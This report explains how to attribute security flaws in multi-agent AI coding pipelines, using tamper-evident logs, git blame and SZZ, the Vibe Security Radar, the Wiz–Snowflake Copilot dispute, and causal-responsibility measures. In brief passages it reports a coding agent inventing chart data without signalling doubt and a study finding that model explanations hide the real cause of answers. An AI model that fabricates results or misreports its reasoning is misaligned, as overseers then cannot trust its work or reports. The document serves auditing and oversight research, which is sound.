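SHA-256 is a standard hashing method. Changing a single character of a file gives a completely different hash, so if the released file's hash does not begin with `7a3f`, the file changed after the review. The `input_context` hash identifies a stored copy of everything the reviewer received, including the instruction to check only that the feature did what the user asked. The permissions show that the reviewer could not have opened the old invoice function if it was stored outside `src/reports`.

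The approval line identifies the person who decided that nobody needed to review this kind of code. That may matter more to the company's managers than anything an agent wrote. Rerunning the step would require more information, such as the state of the files and tools when it first ran.

### A history for each piece of code

A record of handoffs misses the many revisions a coder may make to a file before passing it on. Ordinary version control shows which commit last changed a line, but not which test failure prompted the change. In *TraceCoder*, Alssadi, Syed and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent that keeps this history for each snippet.

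The agent writes a first version of the program, has a model write tests, and runs them. When a test fails, a model returns a revised file and an explanation of the problem. The system compares the two files and leaves unchanged snippets alone. For each changed snippet, it keeps the old version, marks it inactive, and links the new version to it. It also stores the test, the round, the raw error message and the model's explanation. Anyone can then reconstruct the file as it stood in any round.

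TraceCoder labels each snippet with a text key that sorts alphabetically. A new snippet between keys `0` and `1` can get the key `0V`, and no other key has to change. Line numbers would be poor labels because inserting one line renumbers all the lines below it.

Alssadi and colleagues tried the system on 30 small programming exercises, such as converting Roman numerals. On average, 30% of snippets had at least one recorded repair, which reflects how much the code needed fixing, not how well the tracing worked. A typical database took up only 52 to 68 kilobytes. The largest, from a run of just over two hours, took up 480 kilobytes.

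This history misses silent failures, because only a failing test creates an entry. Alssadi and colleagues interpret a snippet without entries as one that the model got right at the first attempt. The portal's unsafe join passed every test, so it would have no entries either. Another weakness is that the system attaches a round's failure to every snippet that changed in that round, including any that the model tidied up for other reasons.

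### What hashes and signatures prove

After a break-in, the company or one of its vendors may be tempted to change the log. A hash chain makes this harder. Each record includes the hash of the previous record, and its own hash covers both that value and its own contents:

hash of record *n* = SHA-256(hash of record *n* − 1, contents of record *n*)

If someone changes the reviewer's verdict in record 9 from "approved" to "rejected", the record's hash no longer matches its contents. If they recalculate the hash, it no longer matches the value in record 10. Correcting that value causes the same mismatch in the next record, and so on to the end of the log. *KYA* traces this technique to work on secure logs in the late 1990s.

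Someone with full control of the log can still recalculate the whole chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, therefore lets its operator copy the latest hash to an outside store that nobody can overwrite. A rewritten chain would not match that copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for the same purpose. Without an outside copy, someone could also delete the last few records unnoticed, because the shorter chain would still be consistent. A chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded.

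Digital signatures add evidence of who made a record. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In-toto, an open framework for securing the steps in making software, uses signed attestations. Each attestation identifies a file by its hash and contains a claim about it, such as which system built it or that a particular scan ran on it.

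SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that sets requirements for build provenance. A build turns source code into the program that ships, and its provenance records the source code, build system and settings used. At level 1 the provenance only has to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs it, and level 3 requires that service to keep its signing keys away from the build's own steps and to isolate builds from each other.

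For the portal, a valid attestation would show that a particular build service produced the released program from a particular revision of the source code. This would rule out someone having slipped in the flaw during the build. The vulnerable portal could still have a valid signature, because the attestation would not show that the revision was safe, that the reviewer looked at it carefully, or that the coder wrote it without copying.

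The same limits apply if agents sign their own work. *Auditable Agents* suggests Sigstore, a service that made signing practical for open-source projects, as a model for signing agents' actions. A signature on a review verdict would make it hard for the reviewer's vendor to deny the verdict later. But if the agent can use the key, an attacker who takes over the agent can sign false records. *aiAuthZ* keeps all keys out of the environment where the agent runs.

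### How much fuller records help

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the completeness of a trace matters for failure attribution, the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run. An earlier benchmark, Who&When, stored only the agents' outputs, and they found that in at least 21% of its 184 failures a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three agent systems and includes the full input to every step, the agents' configurations, and the systems' code and design.

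Human experts labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each run. A language-model agent then searched the trace for both, with different parts of the record removed:

| Available record | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or design information | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative improvement in accuracy at finding the step, or about 13 percentage points. Letting the agent rerun parts of the failed run raised accuracy to 33%.

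The pipeline has to record each agent's inputs because the output doesn't show what the agent had to work with, such as whether anyone had told the portal's reviewer to check security. In the benchmark, when a later role had the explicit job of catching a mistake and missed it, the experts blamed that role instead of the one that made the mistake. Applying that rule to the portal requires knowing what the reviewer's job was.

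The results may not carry over well to silent failures in coding pipelines. Only 44 of the 220 runs were programming tasks, all from SWE-agent, which uses a single agent. The failures were also visible, and the searching agent was given the correct answer. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 59% for identifying the responsible agent and 26% for identifying the step. The experts agreed only moderately on the step before discussing their differences (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Still, even with the full log and the correct answer, the searching agent named the wrong step about 70% of the time, so a full log helps an investigation but isn't enough to complete it.

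### Summaries, stated reasons and costs

Full traces are long, but an agent that summarises them can shorten or obscure how it really made its decisions. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, based on their use of coding agents to extend fusion research software at Idaho National Laboratory. In one task, an agent invented some of the data points it was supposed to read from a chart, and showed no sign of doubt. A summary by the same agent would probably have listed that task as done.

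Bhave and colleagues also required the agents to store their raw session logs with the code. In long sessions the agents sometimes overlooked written instructions, so the team recommends a script that adds the log whenever someone saves a change to version control.

The raw log may not show why an agent acted, because the agent's stated reasoning may not be the real cause. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. If the portal's coder wrote that it had chosen the unsafe join "for consistency with existing code", that would be a lead that still needed checking. Ojewale and colleagues point out more broadly that audit trails can verify the order of events but not that one caused another.

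Keeping everything is also expensive, because raw logs pile up quickly. Bhave and colleagues suggest keeping recent logs in full and compressing or simplifying older ones. That suits ordinary debugging better than security, where a flaw may be discovered years after an agent wrote it. It might be safer to keep the full log for as long as the code is in use.

A full log is a security risk because it may contain customers' data from test files, or passwords the coder came across in a configuration file. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal or sensitive content as possible, and preferring metadata to raw text. Chen and colleagues' results show that this would make a flaw harder to trace, since the inputs are what an investigator most needs. As a compromise, *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents and makes them unrecoverable after a set period, but keeps the hashes and decisions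 in the chain. After that period, the company could still prove that the reviewer approved a certain file, but not what the reviewer had been told.

Vendors also have secrets and may refuse to hand over their agents' prompts. Ojewale and colleagues propose that each company publish a signed reference to its private record, along with hashes and a few non-sensitive details. In a dispute over the portal, the reviewer's vendor could show the prompt to a neutral expert, who would check it against the hash published before the break-in.

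### No common format yet

As of early December 2026, no format for agent traces appears to have become standard. PROV is a stable standard but has no built-in terms for prompts or model calls. PROV-AGENT extends PROV, but it is the work of one research group. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, has been developing common names for data about model calls and agents, but these were still labelled as under development in 2025. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists several competing projects for tamper-evident agent logs and a proposed format submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The proposed format uses hash chains and optional signatures, but is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing.

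Legal pressure to agree on a format is uneven. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that rules for vehicle software already require end-to-end traceability, while agents in power grids, robotics and communication networks have no equivalent requirement. It predicts that the first requirement covering several of these industries will come only after an incident. Until then, a company that buys its planner from one vendor and its reviewer from another has to agree on the log fields in its contracts with them, or record the handoffs itself.

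## From a vulnerable line back to the commit and the tool that wrote it

If a company has kept no record of its agents' work, an investigator may still have the repository, which holds the program's files and the history of changes to them. Developers and agents save their changes in batches called commits, each with a date, a message, and the author's name and email address. With this history alone, an investigator can often find the commit that introduced a vulnerable line, but finding out whether a person or an AI tool wrote the line is much harder. In August 2026 the security company Wiz publicly blamed GitHub's AI for a flaw that a human engineer had apparently committed.

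### From the fix back to the cause

Git, the standard program for keeping such histories, has a command called `git blame`. For each line of a file, it lists the last commit that changed the line, with the author and date. On the portal's download function, the result would look roughly like this:

```
c41d  coder-agent  2026-09-14  path = join("/srv/portal/reports", requested_name)
c41d  coder-agent  2026-09-14  return open(path)
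```

Commit `c41d`, made from the coder agent's account on 14 September, added both lines.

This works if the investigator already knows which line is at fault. If not, the later repair usually shows where to look. Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller turned this idea into an algorithm in 2005, now called SZZ after their initials. It has four steps:

1. Find the fix commit, the one that repaired the flaw, for instance by searching commit messages for the number of the bug report.
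2. Compare the code before and after the fix, and list the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. Run `git blame` on those lines in the version just before the fix.
4. Treat the commits it lists as suspects, and normally discard any that are newer than the first report of the bug.

Suppose the company repairs the portal in October with this change, where a minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign an added one:

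```
- path = join("/srv/portal/reports", requested_name)
+ path = resolve(join("/srv/portal/reports", requested_name))
+ if not is_inside(path, "/srv/portal/reports"):
+     return not_found()
  return open(path)
```

The fix deleted one line. `c41d` was the last commit to change that line before the fix, so `c41d` is the suspect. SZZ assumes that the lines a fix has to change are the lines that caused the bug, which is true here.

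But the search stops at the report download and doesn't reach the old invoice function. Git has an option that looks for lines copied from other files, but the lines have to match. If the coder changed `invoices` to `reports` in the folder path, git would probably treat the line as new.

### Renamed variables, missing checks and squashed commits

Later edits can hide the commit that introduced a flaw. Suppose a developer tidied the portal's code on 1 October and renamed `requested_name` to `filename`. `git blame` would then list the developer's commit, although it had nothing to do with the flaw. Git can ignore spacing changes, follow moved lines, and skip particular commits, such as one that reformatted the whole codebase, but it can't detect that renaming a variable leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. A person who reads the developer's commit will see that the line was already unsafe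 and can run `git blame` again on the previous version. An automated search through thousands of flaws needs another way to determine whether the line was already unsafe.

SZZ has a bigger problem with flaws of omission, because the fix may only add lines:

```
  path = join("/srv/portal/reports", requested_name)
+ check_inside(path, "/srv/portal/reports")
  return open(path)
```

Here the second step of SZZ finds no deleted or changed lines, so there is nothing to trace. Some later versions trace the neighbouring lines instead. That would work for the portal, where one commit added the whole function. In an older program, the lines around a missing permission check may come from several people over many years, and perhaps none of them had any reason to add the check.

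This is a serious gap for coding agents, since omission was the most common kind of silent failure in the Tampere study. Often the agent had kept a dangerous call that was already in the code. A proper fix would have to change that call, so SZZ could trace the line, but the trace would lead to whoever first wrote it. The agent that left the call in place never touched the line, so it would not appear in the trace.

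A line may also have started out safe. A function that opens any file by name does little harm while only the company's own scripts use it. If a later commit connects it to a public web page, that commit creates the vulnerability, but SZZ may still trace the flaw to the older commit. Sometimes the fault is outside the program's code. *VibeGuard* (2026), a proposal for security checks on AI-generated code, gives the example of a leak from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code that was caused entirely by the software's packaging settings.

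Merging can remove detail too. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which may contain dozens of commits. Somebody then merges it into the main branch, the version that everyone shares. GitHub offers a "squash merge", which combines the commits into one. This keeps the main history short, but `git blame` then lists the same commit for every line that the pull request changed. If the portal's coder wrote a function in one commit and the tester patched it in another, nobody could tell from the main branch alone which agent wrote which line.

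GitHub adds the other contributors to the end of the squashed commit's message, in lines called co-author trailers:

```
Add report download

Co-authored-by: Tester Agent <tester@example.com>
```

A trailer applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the tester wrote or whether the tester touched the vulnerable file. An investigator can check the original commits, which are usually still available on the pull request's page.

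### Searching public vulnerabilities for AI tools

Some coding tools automatically add a commit trailer with their own name. *Vibe Security Radar*, from Georgia Tech's software security lab SSLab, uses such traces to find public vulnerabilities that AI-generated code introduced. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI and accepting the result without reading it closely.

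The Vibe Security Radar has six tiers:

1. It loads published security advisories from two large collections, OSV and the GitHub Advisory Database.
2. It searches the references in the National Vulnerability Database, which the American government runs, for links to the commits or pull requests that fixed each flaw.
3. If it still has no fix commit, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number.
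4. It downloads the repository and traces the fix back to suspect commits in the manner of SZZ.
5. It checks each suspect commit for signs of 40 AI coding tools, such as co-author trailers, the email addresses of bots, and typical phrases in commit messages.
6. A language model works out from the fix what the vulnerability was, then judges whether each AI-marked commit actually introduced it and writes out the causal chain.

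A case is excluded if the model classifies every AI-marked commit as unrelated or an unlikely cause. The fifth tier also excludes automatic tools that don't write code with AI, such as Dependabot, which updates a program's outside packages.

The sixth tier matters because a fix commit often contains unrelated changes. A developer who repairs a login flaw may correct a help page in the same commit, and plain SZZ would also trace the flaw to whoever wrote the help page. The Radar therefore has the language model pick out the files that matter for security and traces only those.

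According to the methodology page, the check uses Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model that may misjudge borderline cases. Georgia Tech SSLab describes a more thorough version in the project's code repository. A first screening removes clearly unrelated commits, though about one in five of the cases it keeps may still be wrong. An agent with access to the project's history then investigates, using up to 50 tool calls. This version also splits squash merges into their original commits, which it fetches from GitHub.

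### 74 cases, and probably many more

By 20 March 2026 the Radar had linked 74 CVEs to AI tools, out of 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of them critical and 25 high severity. The latest published count appears to be 78 out of 46,831 advisories, covering 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026.

One of the listed flaws closely resembles the portal's. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, put an external key into a file path without checking it, so an attacker could write files outside the intended folder. The dashboard lists Claude Code as the tool that wrote the flawed code.

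The Radar found about 18 cases in 2025, then 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Cases are counted by when the flaw was published, not when a tool wrote it. The increase could reflect more AI-written code, more tools that sign their work, or more people looking for flaws in such code.

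The count can't be used to work out what share of vulnerabilities comes from AI. The Radar had a fix for only 24% of the advisories, so it could not start tracing the other 35,600 or so. Where it did have a fix, a missing AI signature doesn't mean a human wrote the code. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told The Register that it only means the team could not detect AI involvement.

Zhao gave Infosecurity Magazine several reasons why the true number must be higher. The suggestions that GitHub Copilot makes while a programmer types leave no trace in a commit. Developers can also delete trailers. OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories. Its developers relied heavily on vibe coding but removed most of the traces, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Many vulnerabilities never get a public identifier, and the Radar doesn't cover closed-source programs.

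Zhao estimates that the real number across open-source software is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700. Zhao extrapolated this from projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical. Still, the real number is very likely higher than the count, because there are many ways for an AI tool to leave no trace.

Georgia Tech SSLab calls its numbers a "strict lower bound", but that holds only if the confirmed cases are correct. The count could include a false case if a model misread the history, or if the Radar relied on a trailer from a squash merge that it failed to split into the original commits. The lab warns that its results may contain errors, so "probably too low" would be a safer description.

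The missing traces also make it risky to compare tools. Claude Code appears most often in the list, but Zhao says this is mainly because it always leaves a signature. A company that ranked tools by these counts would penalise the ones that consistently sign their work.

The team next plans to recognise AI-written code from features of the code itself, such as how it names variables and handles errors. That could identify cases without a signature, but it would give a probability rather than a name in the commit history. Two agents that run on the same model would also be hard to tell apart.

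### How Copilot got the blame for a Snowflake flaw

The Snowflake dispute began with a real vulnerability in one of the company's public GitHub repositories. Snowflake stores and analyses data for other businesses, and the repository holds a program that connects its service to Microsoft's .NET platform. The repository also contained a workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically when a particular event occurs. This one ran whenever anybody opened an issue (a bug report or request). An earlier version handled the issue's title safely, but a change removed that protection and let outsiders run commands through the workflow.

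Snowflake merged the change on 18 June 2026. Five days later, Red Agent, an AI tool that Wiz uses to look for security flaws, found the problem. Wiz reported it and Snowflake repaired the workflow the same day. Snowflake found no evidence of unauthorised access.

In *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira*, which Wiz published on 17 August, Nagli (2026) wrote that an AI "autofix" commit had created the flaw. Copilot Autofix is a GitHub feature that suggests fixes for security problems, so a security tool appeared to have introduced the vulnerability. The evidence was that the commit that introduced the unsafe line listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" as a co-author.

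Nagli had the right commit on the main branch. SZZ would have found it too, because Snowflake's repair replaced the unsafe lines, and `git blame` would lead from those lines to the merge of 18 June. But that merge had squashed the pull request's commits into one. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* recounts that reporters at The Hacker News looked at the original commits and found that Copilot's commit had changed a different file. The unsafe change was in a commit from 25 August 2025, which GitHub attributes to a named Snowflake engineer. The squash put Copilot's co-author line on the same commit as the engineer's code.

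The older date also shows that somebody wrote the unsafe lines almost ten months before they reached the main branch, and about a month after GitHub published a warning against exactly this pattern. The dates on the main branch do not show this.

Wiz corrected its post about eight hours after publishing it. In the new version, Wiz described Copilot as a co-author that had checked the merged pull request and cleared it without detecting the vulnerability. Wiz added, "It's unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted." The Register, which had repeated the original claim, changed its headline and apologised to its readers.

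### Did an AI review pass the change?

The two companies still give different accounts of the review. GitHub investigated internally and concluded that a human wrote the contributions that led to the vulnerability. It also says that Copilot Autofix neither reviewed nor contributed to them.

Wiz agrees that Copilot did not write the flawed lines but maintains that GitHub's AI missed them. In ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said that Copilot contributed other code to the pull request and that GitHub Advanced Security, which Luttwak called an AI code scanner, scanned the vulnerable lines without flagging them. Luttwak also conceded that looking at the co-authors of a pull request "is not enough".

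The Next Web concluded that the accounts cannot both be true. This is true of the wording in Wiz's corrected post if "Copilot" there means Copilot Autofix. But Luttwak's more specific claim is compatible with GitHub's, because scanning code and suggesting repairs are separate jobs. In Zorz's (2026) interview, *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI*, GitHub vice president Marcelo Oliveira described Autofix as repairing code that an alert has flagged. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes the same order of work for the newer version, released after Snowflake's merge. The scanner could therefore have missed the flaw and raised no alert about the workflow, leaving Autofix with nothing to repair there.

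Calling the scan an "AI review" may also be wrong. Oliveira mentions both GitHub's new AI scanner and its CodeQL scanner, which searches code using human-written queries. If only CodeQL ran on Snowflake's pull request, a conventional program missed the flaw.

News reports and databases have already blurred these differences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw Advanced Security Missed* describes the scan as using Copilot Autofix. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states as fact that Autofix failed to detect the flaw. A researcher counting AI failures from that database would probably include this one.

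Both companies also have commercial reasons to prefer their own versions. Google owns Wiz, while Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence than logs from the time would be:

| Open question | Record that could settle it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a scanner check the vulnerable file, and was it an AI? | The scan's log, with the scanner's name and version, the exact revision, the files and rules covered, and any alerts | GitHub, and perhaps Snowflake |
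| Did Copilot Autofix examine the workflow? | Autofix's log for the pull request, with the alert that started it, the files it received and its output | GitHub |
| Did any AI help to write the unsafe lines? | Logs from the coding tools that the engineer used in August 2025 | Snowflake, the engineer or the tools' vendors |

The scan log would need to list the files scanned. Otherwise, "no alerts" could mean that the scanner checked the workflow and missed the flaw, or that nobody had set it up to check workflows.

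We may never know whether a tool wrote the code. GitHub's finding that a human wrote it is probably right in the sense that an engineer committed it, but the engineer could have accepted an assistant's suggestion or pasted code from a chatbot. If the tool came from another company, GitHub's logs might contain no sign of it. Someone could ask the engineer, but the engineer might not remember a small change from a year earlier.

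The flaw also shows a limit of the Vibe Security Radar. The flaw never received a CVE, so a search that starts from published advisories would probably miss it, whoever wrote the code. It was in the repository's automation, so Snowflake's customers never received the vulnerable code.

### Which agent inside the tool?

The repository can usually show which commit put a vulnerable line into the main branch. If the original commits survive, it can often show who committed the line first. A signature may also identify the AI tool, but a signature for one file proves little about another. Anyone can fake a trailer or author name in git.

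A commit rarely shows which agent inside the tool was responsible. A trailer naming a coding tool would look the same whether one agent did everything or a planner, coder, reviewer and tester worked together. A company could give each agent its own account and keep their commits separate, which would at least distinguish the coder's lines from the tester's patches. But the history would still omit a planner whose plan never entered the repository and a reviewer that approved the code without changing it.

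`git blame` would often point an investigator to the wrong role, because it tends to lead to the agent that wrote and committed the code even when the flaw was already visible in the plan or design, as it was in most of the Tampere team's multi-agent cases. In the portal, it leads to the coder's commit of 14 September but does not show that the planner had already specified the unsafe join.

An easy improvement would be to put the run's identifier, such as `run-0412`, in every commit message and keep it when squashing. An investigator could then go from the vulnerable line to the commit, and from there to the trace of the agents' work, if the company had kept one.

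## What it means for one agent to be the cause

Suppose the company has complete logs of the portal's run and nobody disputes what any agent did. The agents' vendors could still argue about which agent caused the break-in, because "cause" has several reasonable definitions and the answer depends on which one they use.

To compare them, let P, C, R and T mean that the planner, coder, reviewer and tester made their mistakes. The planner specified the unsafe join, the coder reused the old invoice function, the reviewer approved the code, and the tester tried only harmless file names. The flaw ships if

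```
(P or C) and R and T
```

Either the planner's mistake or the coder's is enough to put the flaw in the code. The coder would have built the unsafe design even if it had ignored the invoice function, and it would have copied the function even if the design had been safe. The flaw ships only if both checks fail, and in the actual run all four agents erred.

| Rule | Definition | Answer for the portal |
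|---|---|---|
| Originator | Earliest role whose output shows the flaw | Planner |
| Decisive error | Earliest mistake whose correction alone prevents the failure | Reviewer's |
| Inevitable failure | Earliest step after which every continuation fails | Tester's |
| Point of commitment | Last step where deciding again could rescue the run | Tester's |
| But-for cause | Any mistake without which the failure would not have happened | Reviewer's and tester's |
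| Actual cause | A mistake that makes the difference, if necessary after other changes | All four |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other changes needed | 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | Average difference a mistake makes over all orders | 1/12, 1/12, 5/12, 5/12 |

The last two rows list the planner, coder, reviewer and tester in that order.

### Rules that pick out one step

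An investigator can name the originator without asking what would have happened if that agent had acted differently. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) refines this idea by distinguishing three positions in a trace. The origin is usually the earliest step at which an agent overlooks a security requirement or chooses an inadequate defence. The introducing write is the edit that puts the vulnerable code in the file. Missed detection opportunities are later steps with little or no security checking specific to the task. In the portal, these would be the planner's design, the coder's edit, and the work of the reviewer and tester.

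This is the Tampere team's second study of silent failures. It used six stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so its findings no longer rest on GPT-4o-mini alone. The researchers confirmed 95 silent failures in 3,684 valid traces (2.6%), compared with 16.5% in the first study. The lower rate is probably due in part to the new models, but the tasks and agent systems also changed.

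In 73 of the 95 cases, the vulnerable code was already in the file the agents received, so no agent's write introduced it. Agents introduced the flaw in 19 cases, and in 14 of those the flaw originated in a step before the edit. The other five came from Aider, a coding tool whose traces contain the whole patch in a single message, so there was no earlier step to find.

In 59 cases, at least one later step missed a chance to catch the flaw. The dedicated security reviewer in AG2, a group chat of agents, missed a chance in 28 of AG2's 32 cases. These counts come from a language model's scores for each step, and nobody tested whether a more thorough check would have caught the flaw.

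The decisive error does require a counterfactual. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced it with the Who&When benchmark. They write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Correcting agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* gives a modified run, τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

```
Z(τ) = 1  and  Z(τ(i,t)) = 0
```

If several mistakes qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. In the portal, correcting only the planner or only the coder does not prevent the release. Correcting either the reviewer or the tester does, and the reviewer acts first, so the reviewer's mistake is the one they would choose.

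The reviewer is the answer only if the other agents' mistakes stay as they were. Zhang and colleagues keep the steps before the correction unchanged but let later actions be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the planner's design would also correct the coder's later work, so the planner's mistake would be decisive. Two careful people could therefore label the same run differently even if they agree on all the facts.

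For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues instead looked for the step at which failure becomes inevitable:

```
t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation
     after step t ends in failure
```

When the reviewer approves the portal's code, the tester can still catch the flaw, so failure becomes inevitable only when the tester passes the code. But it can be hard to decide whether the tester could feasibly catch it. If the tester's instructions ensure that it never tries an attack, it has no real chance of finding the flaw, and failure was inevitable earlier, perhaps before the planner wrote anything.

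*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines the point of commitment by what happens when the same model redoes a step with everything before it unchanged. The method repeats the step and runs the rest of the pipeline many times. Every later agent also decides again in these runs, so an early step can look more important than it is.

Suppose each of the portal's agents would repeat its mistake 80% of the time (an invented figure) and that their decisions are independent. The flaw would then ship this often:

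| Rerun starts from | Flaw ships |
|---|---|
| Planner | 61% |
| Coder | 64% |
| Reviewer | 64% |
| Tester | 80% |

The planner seems to have the largest effect, but nearly all of it comes from giving the reviewer and tester another chance to catch the flaw. Shah therefore chooses the latest step with an effect clearly above zero, which here is the tester's. If the tester would find the flaw only once in a thousand tries, a small experiment would probably miss that effect, and Shah would choose the reviewer's step instead, even though the tester could still have prevented the failure.

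### When two agents can excuse each other

Under the but-for test, an act caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are civil claims for harm. The reviewer's and tester's mistakes meet this test. But the planner's vendor can point out that the coder would have copied the old function anyway, and the coder's vendor can reply that the design already required the unsafe join. Both are right, so under this test neither the planner nor the coder caused the flaw to ship, even though they put it into the program.

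In Halpern's example of the same problem, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned down the forest. The but-for test implies that neither caused the fire.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that avoids this result. It allows an investigator to change other facts before testing whether the suspected cause makes a difference. The fire depends on the match if the lightning doesn't strike. Similarly, the portal's release depends on the planner's mistake if the coder avoids its own. In outline, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

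1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other facts (a contingency) in which changing the event would prevent the outcome. With the event left as it was, the outcome must still occur in that contingency, even if any of the steps leading from the event to the outcome go back to what they actually were.
3. The description of the cause contains nothing unnecessary.

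The second half of condition 2 deals with cases in which one potential cause takes effect before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, but it never hit the bottle. Restoring that fact rules out Billy's throw as a cause.

The planner could be in Billy's position. Suppose the log shows that the coder copied the unsafe line from the invoice function and never used that part of the design. A model that includes where the line came from would no longer count the planner's mistake as a cause, even though that mistake would have produced the same flaw if the coder hadn't copied the function. Whether the planner is a cause could therefore depend on the provenance record. The simpler formula at the start of this section treats the planner and coder alike.

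*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) applies a later version of the definition to teams. In that version, an investigator may hold other facts at their actual values but may not change them separately. The planner's and coder's mistakes then form one joint cause, and each mistake is "part of a cause".

### Degrees of responsibility

Calling all four mistakes causes hides the difference between the planner's, which would matter only if the coder had done better, and the reviewer's, which mattered as things stood. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this difference with a number:

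```
degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)
```

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. An act that isn't a cause has degree 0.

An election illustrates degrees of responsibility. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was necessary, so each supporter has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became necessary, so each has degree 1/6.

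The planner's mistake in the portal affects the outcome only after one other change, correcting the coder. The planner's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and the coder's is the same. The reviewer and tester each affect the outcome without any other change, so each has degree 1. The version for teams gives the same numbers, because the planner and coder form a joint cause with two parts.

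The degrees add up to 3, so they aren't shares, and nobody could use them directly to divide a bill. But *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that they broadly match how people allocate responsibility.

### Dividing the failure with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does divide blame into shares. The calculation starts with a pipeline in which every agent works correctly, then adds the four mistakes one at a time. The mistake whose addition makes the flaw ship gets the blame for that order. Each agent's Shapley value is its average blame over all possible orders. These orders are only a way of counting and have nothing to do with when the agents acted.

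Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, give the standard formula:

```
φ(i) = sum, over every set S of agents without i, of
       |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [v(S with i) − v(S)]
```

For the portal, *n* is 4, |S| is the number of agents in the set, and *v*(S) is 1 if the mistakes of the agents in S are enough for the flaw to ship and 0 otherwise. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in S come before agent *i*.

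The planner's mistake completes the failure only if the reviewer's and tester's have already been added and the coder's has not. The only set that counts is therefore {R, T}, and its weight is 2! × 1!/4! = 2/24. Listing the orders gives the same result:

| Agent | Orders in which its mistake completes the failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | RTPC, TRPC | 2 | 1/12 |
| Coder | RTCP, TRCP | 2 | 1/12 |
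| Reviewer | PTRC, TPRC, CTRP, TCRP, and the 6 orders that end in R | 10 | 5/12 |
| Tester | PRTC, RPTC, CRTP, RCTP, and the 6 orders that end in T | 10 | 5/12 |
| Total | | 24 | 1 |

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the four usual fairness conditions. Agents in interchangeable positions get equal shares, an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares add up to the whole. When two problems are added together, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two problems.

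The planner and coder together get only 1/6, although the flaw would not exist without them. This is because each one's mistake matters only when the other hasn't already introduced the flaw, while the reviewer's and tester's mistakes are both necessary in every case.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

Alechina and colleagues give several reasons to find out who was responsible for a failed plan: to recover from the failure, to decide on sanctions, and to decide whom to trust next time. No single rule for assigning responsibility suits all of these purposes.

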